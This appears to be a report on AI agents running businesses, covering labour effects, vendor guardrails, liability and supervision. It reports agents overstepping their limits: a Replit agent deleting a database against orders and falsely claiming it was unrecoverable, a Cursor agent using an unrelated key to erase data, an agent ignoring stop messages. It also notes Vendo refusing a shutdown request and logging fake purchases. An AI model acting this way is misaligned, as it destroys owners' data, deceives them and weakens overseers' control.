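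The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

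Agents have improved much faster on the index than in the shop trials, but the index leaves out most of running a business. Somebody else has already found the client, agreed on the job and written the instructions. A founder who does those things could benefit greatly from an agent that completes two projects in five to a professional standard. A company with no people would also need its agents to win the work and recognise the three projects in five that were not good enough to send. The index also doesn't show how an agent would handle a client who kept changing the instructions or refused to pay.

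### Compounding error

Running a business takes many steps, so even a small error rate per step can make the whole job likely to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and any single error ruins the job, it completes a job of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that is 99 percent reliable per step has about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps. At 99.9 percent, the chance rises to about 90 percent.

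Small improvements in reliability can make much longer jobs possible. An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step has about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps, while one that is 99.9 percent reliable has about the same chance of completing 1,000. This may help explain how agents can quickly go from failing at most long tasks to completing many of them.

But agents can notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1 percent of steps but catches nine out of ten in time, only 0.1 percent of its steps do lasting damage. Its chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 37 percent to 90 percent. Businesses can also survive many errors. A shop that pays too much for chocolate loses a few dollars and can find another supplier.

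Vending-Bench supports this objection. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If any error were fatal, an agent that was 99.9 percent reliable on each message would have a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 of them. Yet the best models show no decline over the year, so they either make very few mistakes or, more plausibly, recover from most of those they make.

Real businesses give agents more opportunities to overlook a mistake. Before the June conference, about 25 Fortune journalists asked Vendo, an Andon Labs agent, to buy supplies for attendees. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. A false record is worse than a missing one because an agent that checks its records will conclude that nothing is wrong. Vendo eventually found the problem and rushed to order everything the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived just in time.

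In several other cases, people caught mistakes the agents had missed. An employee stopped the onion contract, the baristas kept the eggs out of the oven, and Andon Labs reminded Luna of its own rules. A second agent doesn't necessarily help, since Claudius and its boss made the same mistake about onions. Bottleneck Labs could void Qwen's invoices, but some errors, such as the emails Grok sent, can't be undone.

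### Which limits better models could remove

Better models and tools will probably fix most of the agents' memory and arithmetic mistakes. Claudius sold at a loss less often once it could see what its stock had cost, and a complete purchase record could prevent mistakes like Mona's duplicate orders. Mona and Luna also began work in April with models that are now well behind the best. The shop and café would probably waste less money if Andon Labs gave them to Fable 5.2. This would be a useful test because the premises and staff could stay the same.

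The physical limits depend on robots as well as models. Petersson joked that there is "no API for a coffee maker", meaning that software has no standard way to operate one. Luna could order more candles in the middle of the night but could not open the shop when its employee was late. A purely online business avoids this problem, though it has competitors everywhere.

Some legal obstacles would remain even for a perfect model. Fable declined to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, calling it "a false statement about identity", and Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Gemini 4 Neon invented dates of birth twice and got further without a person's help, so under the present rules an honest agent may need more human help than a dishonest one. No model has a date of birth, so either a person has to sign up or the websites and laws have to change.

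A business may also fail because of the idea rather than the management. A café with fewer than ten purchases a day may have the wrong location or menu, and a good human manager might fail there too. The trials don't show which cause was responsible, because Andon Labs did not open a second café with a human manager and the same budget. A better model might choose a more promising idea or recommend closing, but choosing a business depends partly on information that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as whether people on a particular street want another café.

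Manipulation by customers will be harder to eliminate, because people try new methods when old ones stop working. Anthropic blames many of Claudius's concessions on models' training to be helpful, which made it bargain like "a friend who just wants to be nice". In the second phase, an employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Vendo, by contrast, rejected an order backed by a letter that a Fortune editor had used Claude to forge on a hotel's letterhead.

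Vendo also refused when a Fortune employee asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. Refusing was sensible if the employee had no authority over it. But its owners need to be able to shut it down, and the test did not show whether Vendo would have obeyed Andon Labs.

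## What happened to jobs and profits at firms that adopted AI

Several large companies that promised to do more with fewer people have had a year or more to try. Some did reduce their headcount, but AI was rarely the only reason, and in a few cases much of the reduction came before they adopted AI.

### Telling replacement from other cuts

Suppose a company has 100 support workers who handle 10,000 cases a month. An AI agent resolves 4,000 of those cases each month for several months without a rise in complaints, and the company then cuts 40 jobs. This is replacement, because the AI was already doing the work when the company cut the jobs.

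The company could also cut the 40 jobs first and hope that AI will later be able to do the work. Until then, each remaining worker has two-thirds more cases to handle. Or the company may need money for AI. If each worker costs $75,000 a year, the cut frees $3 million a year, which it can spend on AI projects that have nothing to do with support. A third possibility is that it hired too many people and prefers to tell investors that AI is the reason for the cut. The announcement could read the same in every case, so readers need other evidence to tell which explanation is right.

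| Evidence | Suggests replacement | Suggests another cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | AI did the work before the staff left | Cuts began before the AI was in use |
| Jobs cut | Those whose tasks the AI does | Whole projects, or layers of management |
| Afterwards | Service holds up without new staff | The company rehires, outsources or drops the work |
| Money | Costs fall where the AI is in use | Spending on AI absorbs the savings on wages |

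Forrester argued in January 2026 that many companies announcing AI layoffs had no tested system ready to do the work. It said they were cutting jobs for financial reasons and attributing the cuts to AI they hoped to have later. It had also predicted that employers would quietly refill half of the jobs they said they were cutting because of AI, often abroad or at lower pay. The companies reply that AI already lets a smaller staff do as much or more.

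### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, has made that case the longest. In February 2024 it said a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Fortune (2024) reported that the chatbot had cut repeat inquiries by 25 percent and shortened the average conversation from 11 minutes to two. That August the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said he hoped to cut the workforce to about 2,000 employees but set no deadline.

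Klarna had around 7,000 employees in 2022 and has since shrunk to about 3,000, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. The chatbot can't explain much of this. By the end of 2023, before Klarna announced the chatbot, headcount was already about a quarter below the year's average. Klarna also outsources customer service, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, so most of the 700 agents would have been on other companies' payrolls. Klarna's hiring freeze is a better explanation. In 2023 the company stopped most hiring outside engineering and didn't replace people who left. Siemiatkowski says that AI tools absorbed their work. This may well be true of some departments, but the freeze would have reduced headcount even without AI.

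In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Siemiatkowski wanted customers always to be able to talk to a human, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Klarna told Finextra that it was "evolving" its strategy, which is a fair description, since it was mainly testing a new way to staff the work. The recruits would work remotely and log in when they chose, as Uber drivers do, and might eventually replace the "few thousand" outsourced agents Klarna still used. If there were 3,000 of those agents, Klarna's chatbot, which did the work of 700 agents, was handling less than a fifth of the total.

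Klarna's own headcount kept falling, and the company now plans to cut another third by 2030, to Siemiatkowski's figure of 2,000. It may not need layoffs to get there, because employees stay for five years on average, so about a fifth leave each year. With no hiring, 3,000 people would become about 1,900 in two years.

Klarna's revenue reached $1.01 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its loss shrank, but it missed profit expectations, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026). Its annual revenue is roughly $1.3 million per employee, not counting the outsourced agents.

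### Salesforce, Duolingo and Shopify

Salesforce's cut in support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 looks more like replacement, because its AI agents were already answering customers. But Marc Benioff's figures for the help line don't explain the cut. Before the agents, employees took over 10,000 calls a week, only about one for each of the 9,000 support staff, so those calls must have been a small part of their work. Agents may have taken over other support work too. Salesforce said in 2025 that it had stopped refilling support vacancies and had moved hundreds of the staff into jobs such as sales, so the drop of 4,000 is not the number of people who lost their jobs.

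Duolingo cut about a tenth of its contractors in January 2024, more than a year before Luis von Ahn's AI-first memo. Its annual reports show full-time staff rising from about 720 at the end of 2023 to 830 a year later. After the backlash against the memo, von Ahn said that Duolingo was still hiring employees as fast as before. As at Klarna, employee counts leave out the people the policy affected most.

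Shopify had about 11,600 employees at the end of 2022, 8,300 a year later and 8,100 at the end of 2024, according to its annual reports. Nearly all of the decline came in 2023, when it laid off a fifth of its staff and sold its logistics business. Chief executive Tobi Lütke's rule that teams must try AI before hiring came in 2025, so it can't have caused the decline, though it may help keep headcount from rising again. Shopify's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, said in 2025 that the company still planned to take on about 1,000 interns in a year.

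### Block

Block's cut from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000 is the hardest to classify. In August 2026, Jack Dorsey said that AI was helping the company develop and release products faster with nearly half its staff gone (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). If so, Block was right that it could manage with fewer people. But faster releases don't show whether AI did the departed employees' work or whether some of that work was unnecessary.

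Dorsey has since put more emphasis on management as a reason for the cut. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reports that he said the chain of command was slowing the flow of information and that he wanted fewer bosses. AI might carry information that managers used to pass along, but companies removed layers of managers long before they had language models. Block had also grown very quickly. Even after the cut, it had over 50 percent more employees than the roughly 3,800 it had at the end of 2019, before the pandemic.

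Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief, now expects AI agents to appear on organisation charts. *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) links such reorganisations to the need to show a return on AI. A company under that pressure has a reason to cut staff whether or not the AI is ready.

### Cuts that companies planned and cuts they made

Surveys suggest that the well-known companies are unusual. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 heads of customer service in autumn 2025 and found that only 31 percent had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff by early 2027, even though customer service is among the easiest work to automate.

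Companies also tend to expect more job cuts than they make. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents at companies using AI expected it to reduce their total workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14 percent said it had. The two surveys drew on different samples, but 552 people answered both, and their answers showed the same pattern. Expectations have still risen, with 39 percent now expecting a reduction in the coming year. They could be right this time, because agents have improved a great deal.

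Some employers have also taken people back. *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (International Business Times, 2026) describes a survey in which 52 percent of US and British workers had come across employees returning after AI displaced them, often asking for higher pay and more security. The share of companies that rehired could be lower, because many workers at one large company could know about the same few returning colleagues.

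### Missing jobs and missing juniors

If employers mostly shrink by not hiring, layoff announcements will leave out much of the effect on jobs. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, tried to measure this effect by projecting the 2005 to 2019 growth in US white-collar jobs to the present. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the country has about 31.9 million such jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend predicts. The researchers conclude that companies never hired the missing workers.

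The number depends heavily on the trend line. White-collar employment has actually fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Something other than AI probably started the decline, because April 2023 was only five months after the release of ChatGPT, too soon for AI to have taken over much work. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while across the whole economy the share hardly changed.

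Payroll records give stronger evidence about young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data on millions of US workers from the payroll company ADP, up to June 2026. It finds no widespread job loss across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. For example, if each group had started with 100,000 young workers and the less exposed group had grown to 110,000, the most exposed group would have about 89,000. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

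The main rival explanation is interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and 2023. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates affect total employment, but argue that they don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in occupations exposed to AI. The gap has kept widening since August 2025, which makes a temporary shock less likely, although employers who are unsure about the future often stop hiring juniors first.

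The study classifies occupations, not employers, so it can't show whether the companies that adopted AI are the ones that stopped hiring. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares companies, using job histories and advertisements from 285,000 US firms. It counts a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other companies, mainly because adopters hired fewer junior staff, while senior employment kept rising. Companies that advertise such jobs differ from others in many ways, and some may have been correcting earlier overhiring.

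Employers give a different account. The Strada Institute for the Future of Work surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters in spring 2026. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46 percent said they increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13 percent reduced it, according to Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Both findings could be right, because the survey percentages count employers rather than jobs. If nine small firms each hire one extra junior and a large one hires 50 fewer, 90 percent of employers have increased hiring, but total hiring has fallen by 41. Strada also asked about entry-level hiring in general, which includes warehouse and care work that AI barely affects. For office jobs exposed to AI, payroll records are better evidence than executives' recollections.

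### Call centres

Call centres should show replacement early, because many companies bought AI agents to answer customers. Worldwide call centre headcount is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, with the steepest drop in the latest. From 2009 until then, it had never fallen year on year.

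Revelio, a workforce data firm, also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two grew together until ChatGPT appeared. Call centres then stalled or shrank while other office jobs kept growing, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation. Only 10.8 percent of workers who leave call centres move to better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half take other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

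In the Philippines, however, outsourcing is still growing. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts the industry's workforce at about 1.9 million in 2025, including information technology and other business services as well as call centres. *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) also finds overseas call centre employment rising fast. Jobs moving overseas may partly explain the difference. The decline Revelio found began in rich countries, and an American company that closes a call centre at home and expands one in Manila can still credit AI for its smaller US payroll.

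A fall of 5.3 percent in under three years is also small compared with the reductions vendors say are possible. The head of TaskUs, a large outsourcing firm, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent.

### Profits

In McKinsey's survey, 37 percent of respondents attribute at least some of their company's operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025. Only 6 percent are what McKinsey calls high performers, who credit AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and describe its value as significant. That share hasn't changed either, even though the share of large companies using agents at scale rose from 27 to 40 percent.

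Yet 80 percent of respondents say AI has made them personally more productive. The two findings are compatible. If 100 employees each save three hours of a 40-hour week, the company gains the equivalent of seven or eight workers. Its profit rises only if it sells the extra output or employs fewer people, and it also has to pay for the AI. One respondent in five says running costs have already limited their company's use of AI. People may also overestimate how much time they save.

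The high performers are more likely than other companies to use AI for growth or new products as well as to cut costs. Nearly three-quarters have fundamentally redesigned how some of their work is done, compared with a quarter of the rest. They are also more likely to have decided when a person must check the AI's output. These findings fit the agentic enterprise better than the company without people. But the survey included only 92 high performers, and McKinsey, which sells advice on redesigning work, relied on the companies' own estimates of how much they had earned from AI.

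About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and over 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. In McKinsey's survey, the overall figure is nearly nine in ten, mostly because its respondents tend to work for larger organisations. More than a third work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, while most American businesses are small.

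### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

The most quoted figure on returns is much gloomier. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. News reports turned this into a 95 percent failure rate for pilots.

Their own numbers don't support that version. Sixty percent of organisations had considered an AI tool built for their particular work, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put one into use successfully, so one pilot in four succeeded. The 80 percent of organisations that never ran a pilot can't be counted as failures. About 40 percent of organisations had put general chatbots such as ChatGPT into use.

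The sample was also small and informal. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed some 300 publicly announced projects. If the 5 percent refers to the 52 organisations, it is two or three of them. Success meant that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that paid for itself without anyone noticing would count as a failure. The researchers recommended systems that remember and learn, and NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents, so it had some interest in showing that existing tools fell short. The research was also done in the first half of 2025, before most of the agents that companies now use were available. McKinsey's 37 percent is a better guide, even though it relies on opinion.

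### What an average can hide

Nearly all of these figures combine companies that have given staff a chatbot with the few that have handed whole processes over to AI. Imagine 100 companies with 1,000 employees each. Total employment falls by 2 percent if every company cuts 20 jobs, but also if five companies cut 400 each and the rest cut none. In the first case AI is a modest aid to efficiency, while in the second a few companies have found out how to work with far fewer people, and their competitors may follow. Small average effects therefore can't rule out the autonomous enterprise, though they do show that it isn't common yet.

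The decline in junior hiring matches the first step of Drago and Laine's pyramid replacement, but it would also happen if companies stopped at small teams of experienced people supervising agents, so it doesn't settle which account of the future is right. Profits are better evidence on whether competition forces companies to automate. If companies that handed more work to agents were already beating the rest, more of them should be reporting higher profits as agents spread, and so far they aren't. A manager who wants to keep people on a process can usually still afford to.

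## What the sales material says about guardrails, failure and liability

Agents that act without a person's approval depend on guardrails, which are rules, filters and permission limits meant to prevent forbidden actions. Vendors explain guardrails at length to buyers, but discuss failure mainly in contracts and warnings to investors.

Salesforce is useful for this comparison because it publishes documents about the same agents for different readers. Buyers get a marketing page on guardrails, administrators get training units, lawyers get a contract and a usage policy, and investors get an annual report that includes warnings. McKinsey's post on accountability adds a consultancy's advice. Salesforce doesn't represent the whole industry, though Microsoft gives its investors similar warnings.

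### Permissions, logs and handover to people

De Leon's marketing page *What Are AI Guardrails?* describes several checks besides the permissions and handovers in the bicycle shop's helmet exchange. Software would check the customer's message for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent). A filter would check the reply before the customer saw it, and a log would record every action.

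Salesforce's *Explore Agentforce Guardrails and Trust Patterns* teaches administrators to write instructions for the agent that typically start with words such as "Always" or "Never". It also suggests copying a sales manager on the emails the agent sends.

Some of these controls are much stronger than others. An agent without access to the refund tool can't issue a refund, whatever a customer convinces it of, whereas a written instruction works only if the model follows it. Salesforce calls both guardrails, so a buyer has to ask which ones the software enforces.

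The marketing may also overstate the protection from data masking, which hides sensitive details from the language model. De Leon lists masking among the controls built into Agentforce, but Atlan's *Agentforce data governance* reports that Salesforce's own help pages describe it as disabled for agents. Atlan sells data governance software and gains from pointing out such gaps, but a buyer should still ask Salesforce whether masking applies to agents before giving one medical or financial records.

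### What buyers don't learn

De Leon gives no figure for how often a guardrail fails. The page's statistics are about customers' shortcomings. Deloitte found that only one company in five has a mature way of governing agents, and the accounting firm Grant Thornton found that 78 percent of executives lack strong confidence that they could pass an audit of their AI governance. Yet Salesforce sells a monitoring tool that measures how often agents follow their instructions, so failure figures exist at least for individual customers. If the bicycle shop's agent followed the returns policy 99.5 percent of the time and handled 10,000 exchanges a year, 50 of them would break the policy.

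Neither the marketing page nor the training unit explains how to stop every agent at once or undo an agent's actions. Handing a conversation to an employee stops the agent only in that conversation. A log helps the shop find the orders an agent changed, but the shop also needs a copy of the old data to restore them, and that copy can't undo emails the agent has already sent.

The sales material doesn't cover retiring an agent either. The shop would have to cancel the agent's passwords and scheduled tasks, and find out whether other agents rely on its work. McKinsey comes closest when it suggests that someone, usually in a central IT department, might vet agents and avoid duplicates, since that person would at least have a list of them.

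In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Frank Fagan imagines software that gathers articles, sends them out as a newsletter and collects the subscriptions. If the record of its owner disappeared, the software could go on publishing and taking payments, and nobody would pay tax on the income. Fagan would let the first person to gain control of such software own it, with a bounty if it wasn't worth capturing otherwise. At present, owners usually identify themselves because they want the profits. A forgotten AI purchasing agent inside a large company is a more immediate problem, and good records would solve it without any change in the law.

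Vendors say least about agents that act against their owner's wishes. De Leon attributes bad behaviour to gaps in training data, unusual situations and manipulation by outsiders, and doesn't consider an agent that pursues an aim nobody gave it. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test, and California sued OpenAI in November over allegedly inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

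### The contract and the annual report

Salesforce is more direct about failure when it addresses lawyers and investors.

| Subject | Marketing and training | Contract, usage policy and annual report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Guardrails make agents' behaviour "visible, governable, and auditable" | AI may cause harm in ways "difficult to anticipate, detect or control" |
| Authority | With good guardrails, a company can give AI "real authority" | A person must make the final decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects |
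| Performance | Customers can monitor their agents in near real time | Customers may not use the service for benchmarking |
| Losses | Agents carry a risk of "financial loss", but safe use is possible with planning | Liability stops at 12 months' fees and excludes lost profits |

The warning about control comes from Salesforce's *FY26 Annual Report* (2026). Salesforce also tells investors that poor testing or oversight, "whether by us or others", could stop AI applications from working as intended, and that the danger may grow as it puts AI into more products. Microsoft warned in its annual report for the year to June 2025 that agents acting autonomously may need human review, and that flawed AI could harm customers or society. Companies list risks like these partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warnings aren't predictions, but a buyer would still want to know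 about them.

The rule about final decisions conflicts more directly with the autonomous enterprise. Salesforce's usage policy (2025) requires the person who decides to consider factors beyond the AI's recommendation, and treats a violation as a material breach of contract. Refusing to pay for a family's flooded kitchen probably has a "similarly significant" effect. If the insurer whose agents settle 50,000 claims a year by themselves used Salesforce's agents, it could therefore be in breach whenever they refused such a claim. A person would have to make those decisions, and a clerk who approved every recommendation unread wouldn't satisfy the policy. This safeguard is sensible, but it removes much of the saving the insurer hoped for.

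Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026) limits the company's total liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits. If the bicycle shop spends $6,000 a year on its agent, and the agent sends customers unauthorised discounts that cost the shop $40,000, the shop could recover at most $6,000. It would probably get less, because Salesforce promises only that its services will work materially as its documentation describes, and if they don't, the customer's only remedy is to end the contract and recover fees paid in advance.

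The customer is also responsible for most claims by other people. Salesforce will defend a customer against a claim that its software infringes someone's intellectual property. The customer must defend Salesforce against claims that arise from the customer's data, or from use that breaks the law or the contract, unless Salesforce's own breach caused them.

Terms like these are common in business software, and the limits on damages protect the customer as well as the vendor. Vendors also have a good argument for the limits, since one that earns 60 cents on an exchange can't insure every shop against unlimited losses without charging far more. But a contract with a recruitment agency doesn't cap what an employer owes strangers for an employee's negligence at work. A company that replaces staff with "digital labor" usually keeps the same responsibility but can recover very little from the supplier.

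The ban on benchmarking makes it harder for buyers to learn about failures from one another. Salesforce may aim the ban mainly at competitors, since the company sells customers a tool for monitoring their own agents. But its literal wording would also stop a group of insurers from testing Agentforce against its rivals and comparing error rates.

### What the largest companies disclose

Salesforce discloses more than most companies. *Unmitigated?*, an October 2026 study by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, covered the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and left out product announcements and other marketing. A language model searched the relevant passages for 24 kinds of AI risk, and people checked each company's results. A company counted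 as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

Thirty-two of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risk, and the researchers estimate that 62 percent of the top 1,000 acknowledged none. The risks companies mentioned most often were discrimination, cyberattacks and fraud.

Only four of the top 100 companies, all in the information sector, acknowledged a loss of human agency, which the study defines to include handing key decisions to AI in ways that reduce human control. None of the 100 lower-ranked companies did. Salesforce was counted because it warned that an AI system might send emails "that a sales manager may not have reviewed or approved". Kulveit and colleagues describe a much greater loss of control, so even 4 percent may overstate how many companies have considered such a loss.

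Two of the 100 companies acknowledged that AI might act against human goals, and one mentioned risks from many agents interacting. None mentioned companies racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, which a panel of 272 experts had rated among the most dangerous of the 24 risks. Across all the risks, the researchers found no clear relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it.

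A company that doesn't mention a risk in public may still be managing it. Most of the documents date from 2025 or earlier, when fewer companies used agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because neither was listed. However, 71 of the top 100 described some action to reduce AI risks but rarely connected it to a particular risk. An investor could read about "human oversight" in such a report and not learn whether it was meant to catch biased hiring or an unauthorised payment.

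The researchers want regulators to require a standard set of disclosures, with extra ones for vulnerable industries and for companies that build or deploy AI. They cite Britain, where listed companies cut their carbon emissions by about 8 percent relative to European competitors after the government made them report those emissions. Emissions are easier to measure than a loss of human control, but companies could report how often people overrule their agents.

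### Agents that deleted what they shouldn't have

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it, although he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent then falsely told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

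Amazon had a similar failure in its cloud computing business. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, fix a problem in December 2025, and that its solution was to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. A service that shows customers their costs was down for 13 hours in part of China. Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error", because the engineer involved had broader permissions than intended. It then required a colleague's review before staff could make such changes to live systems.

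PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that a coding agent from Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had run into a password problem while working on a test system. It looked for another way in and found an access key in an unrelated file. The key was meant for managing web addresses but also allowed deletion, and the agent used it to erase the database in nine seconds. This also erased the backups, which were stored in the same place. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data and added a delay before such deletions take effect.

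Stopping an agent can be difficult even when its owner is watching. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the task, and it lost the instruction to wait. It began deleting emails and kept going despite the messages she sent from her phone, so she ran to her computer to shut it down.

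These agents had more access than the job required, and in two cases an instruction was the only safeguard. As far as anyone knows, none of them was attacking its owner. Newer models might follow instructions more reliably, but the companies responded mainly with controls that work even when a model doesn't follow its instructions. The cases can't show how often agents fail, because people post about lost databases and not about routine use.

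### Who answers in law

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy, on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

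Air Canada suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812, including interest and fees. Like Air Canada, the weight-loss company Medvi tried to shift responsibility, blaming outside marketers for its website.

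The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than an action such as deleting a customer's account. But its reasoning would apply easily to an agent, since a company that chooses to let software deal with its customers can hardly blame the software. If the customer complains and wins, the decision and the vendor's contract together leave most of the cost of an agent's mistake with the company that uses it.

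That company's insurance may not pay. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader one that applies to almost any use of AI. Insurers don't have to use these exclusions, and some sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, for example, insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy from the startup Armilla that pays if an AI tool performs worse than expected. Insurers need failure rates to price such a policy, and vendors don't publish them.

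The European Union's AI Act is meant both to prevent harm and to decide who pays for it. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that a person can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

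Even then, the duties won't cover much of what agents do in companies. The high-risk list includes recruitment, decisions about people's creditworthiness, and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims or exchanges of bicycle helmets. An insurer could let agents refuse claims for burst pipes without meeting Article 14, although other laws, including those on data protection, might still require a person to be involved.

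The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft with one Republican backer, would move some of the liability from users to developers. It would make companies that develop advanced models liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and would place government evaluators inside those companies, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A customer harmed by a shop's agent might then have a claim against the model's developer, which the shop's contract with its software vendor couldn't cap. Developers would probably charge more for their models, but they would have a stronger reason to find failures before their customers did. Even if Congress passed the bill, most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

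### The vendors' reply

Vendors answer that customers decide what an agent may do. Salesforce's *Secure Agentforce with Trusted Services* describes permissions and auditing as features that "you control and customize", and the training unit calls for the customer's own leaders to approve the guardrails. That control is a fair reason to give customers much of the responsibility. Salesforce can't know whether a particular shop wants to let its agent refund $50 or $500, and a shop that gives every agent administrator access has made its own mistake.

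But Amazon's case shows that setting permissions correctly is hard even for a company that builds the agent and employs thousands of engineers. A customer can limit an agent's access only as finely as the product allows. Crane could not have known from the key's purpose, which was managing web addresses, that it could also erase a database. The vendor also sees failures across thousands of customers, while each customer sees only its own, so the vendor is better able to choose safe default settings and publish error rates.

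Vendors also argue that guardrails improve with use. De Leon describes monitoring that compares what an agent did with what its owner told it to do, so the company can correct the difference. The changes at Replit and Railway support this, since each removed a danger for other customers as well, although both companies made them only after a customer had lost a database.

Better guardrails may not come with the basic product. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecast that half of the vendors of core accounting and operations software would launch governance modules with automatic audit trails and compliance monitoring that year. It advised buyers to watch the licensing costs. A vendor that sells safety as an extra has a reason to build it, but also to leave it out of the version that most small companies will buy.

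## Whether a few people can supervise many agents

If a company usually bears the losses from mistakes made by the agents it uses, somebody there has to catch those mistakes. Under the industry's plans, very few people would do this job. McKinsey claims that two to five people can supervise 50 to 100 agents, which is specific enough to check with arithmetic.

### Minutes per agent

Two people working an eight-hour day have 960 minutes between them, or less than ten minutes for each of 100 agents. Five people with 50 agents have 48 minutes for each. The table also uses two invented figures: each agent takes 200 actions a day, such as sending an email or changing an order, and gets one in 200 wrong.

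| | Two people, 100 agents | Five people, 50 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per agent per day | 9.6 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Actions per day | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Time per action | 2.9 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| Errors per day | 100 | 50 |

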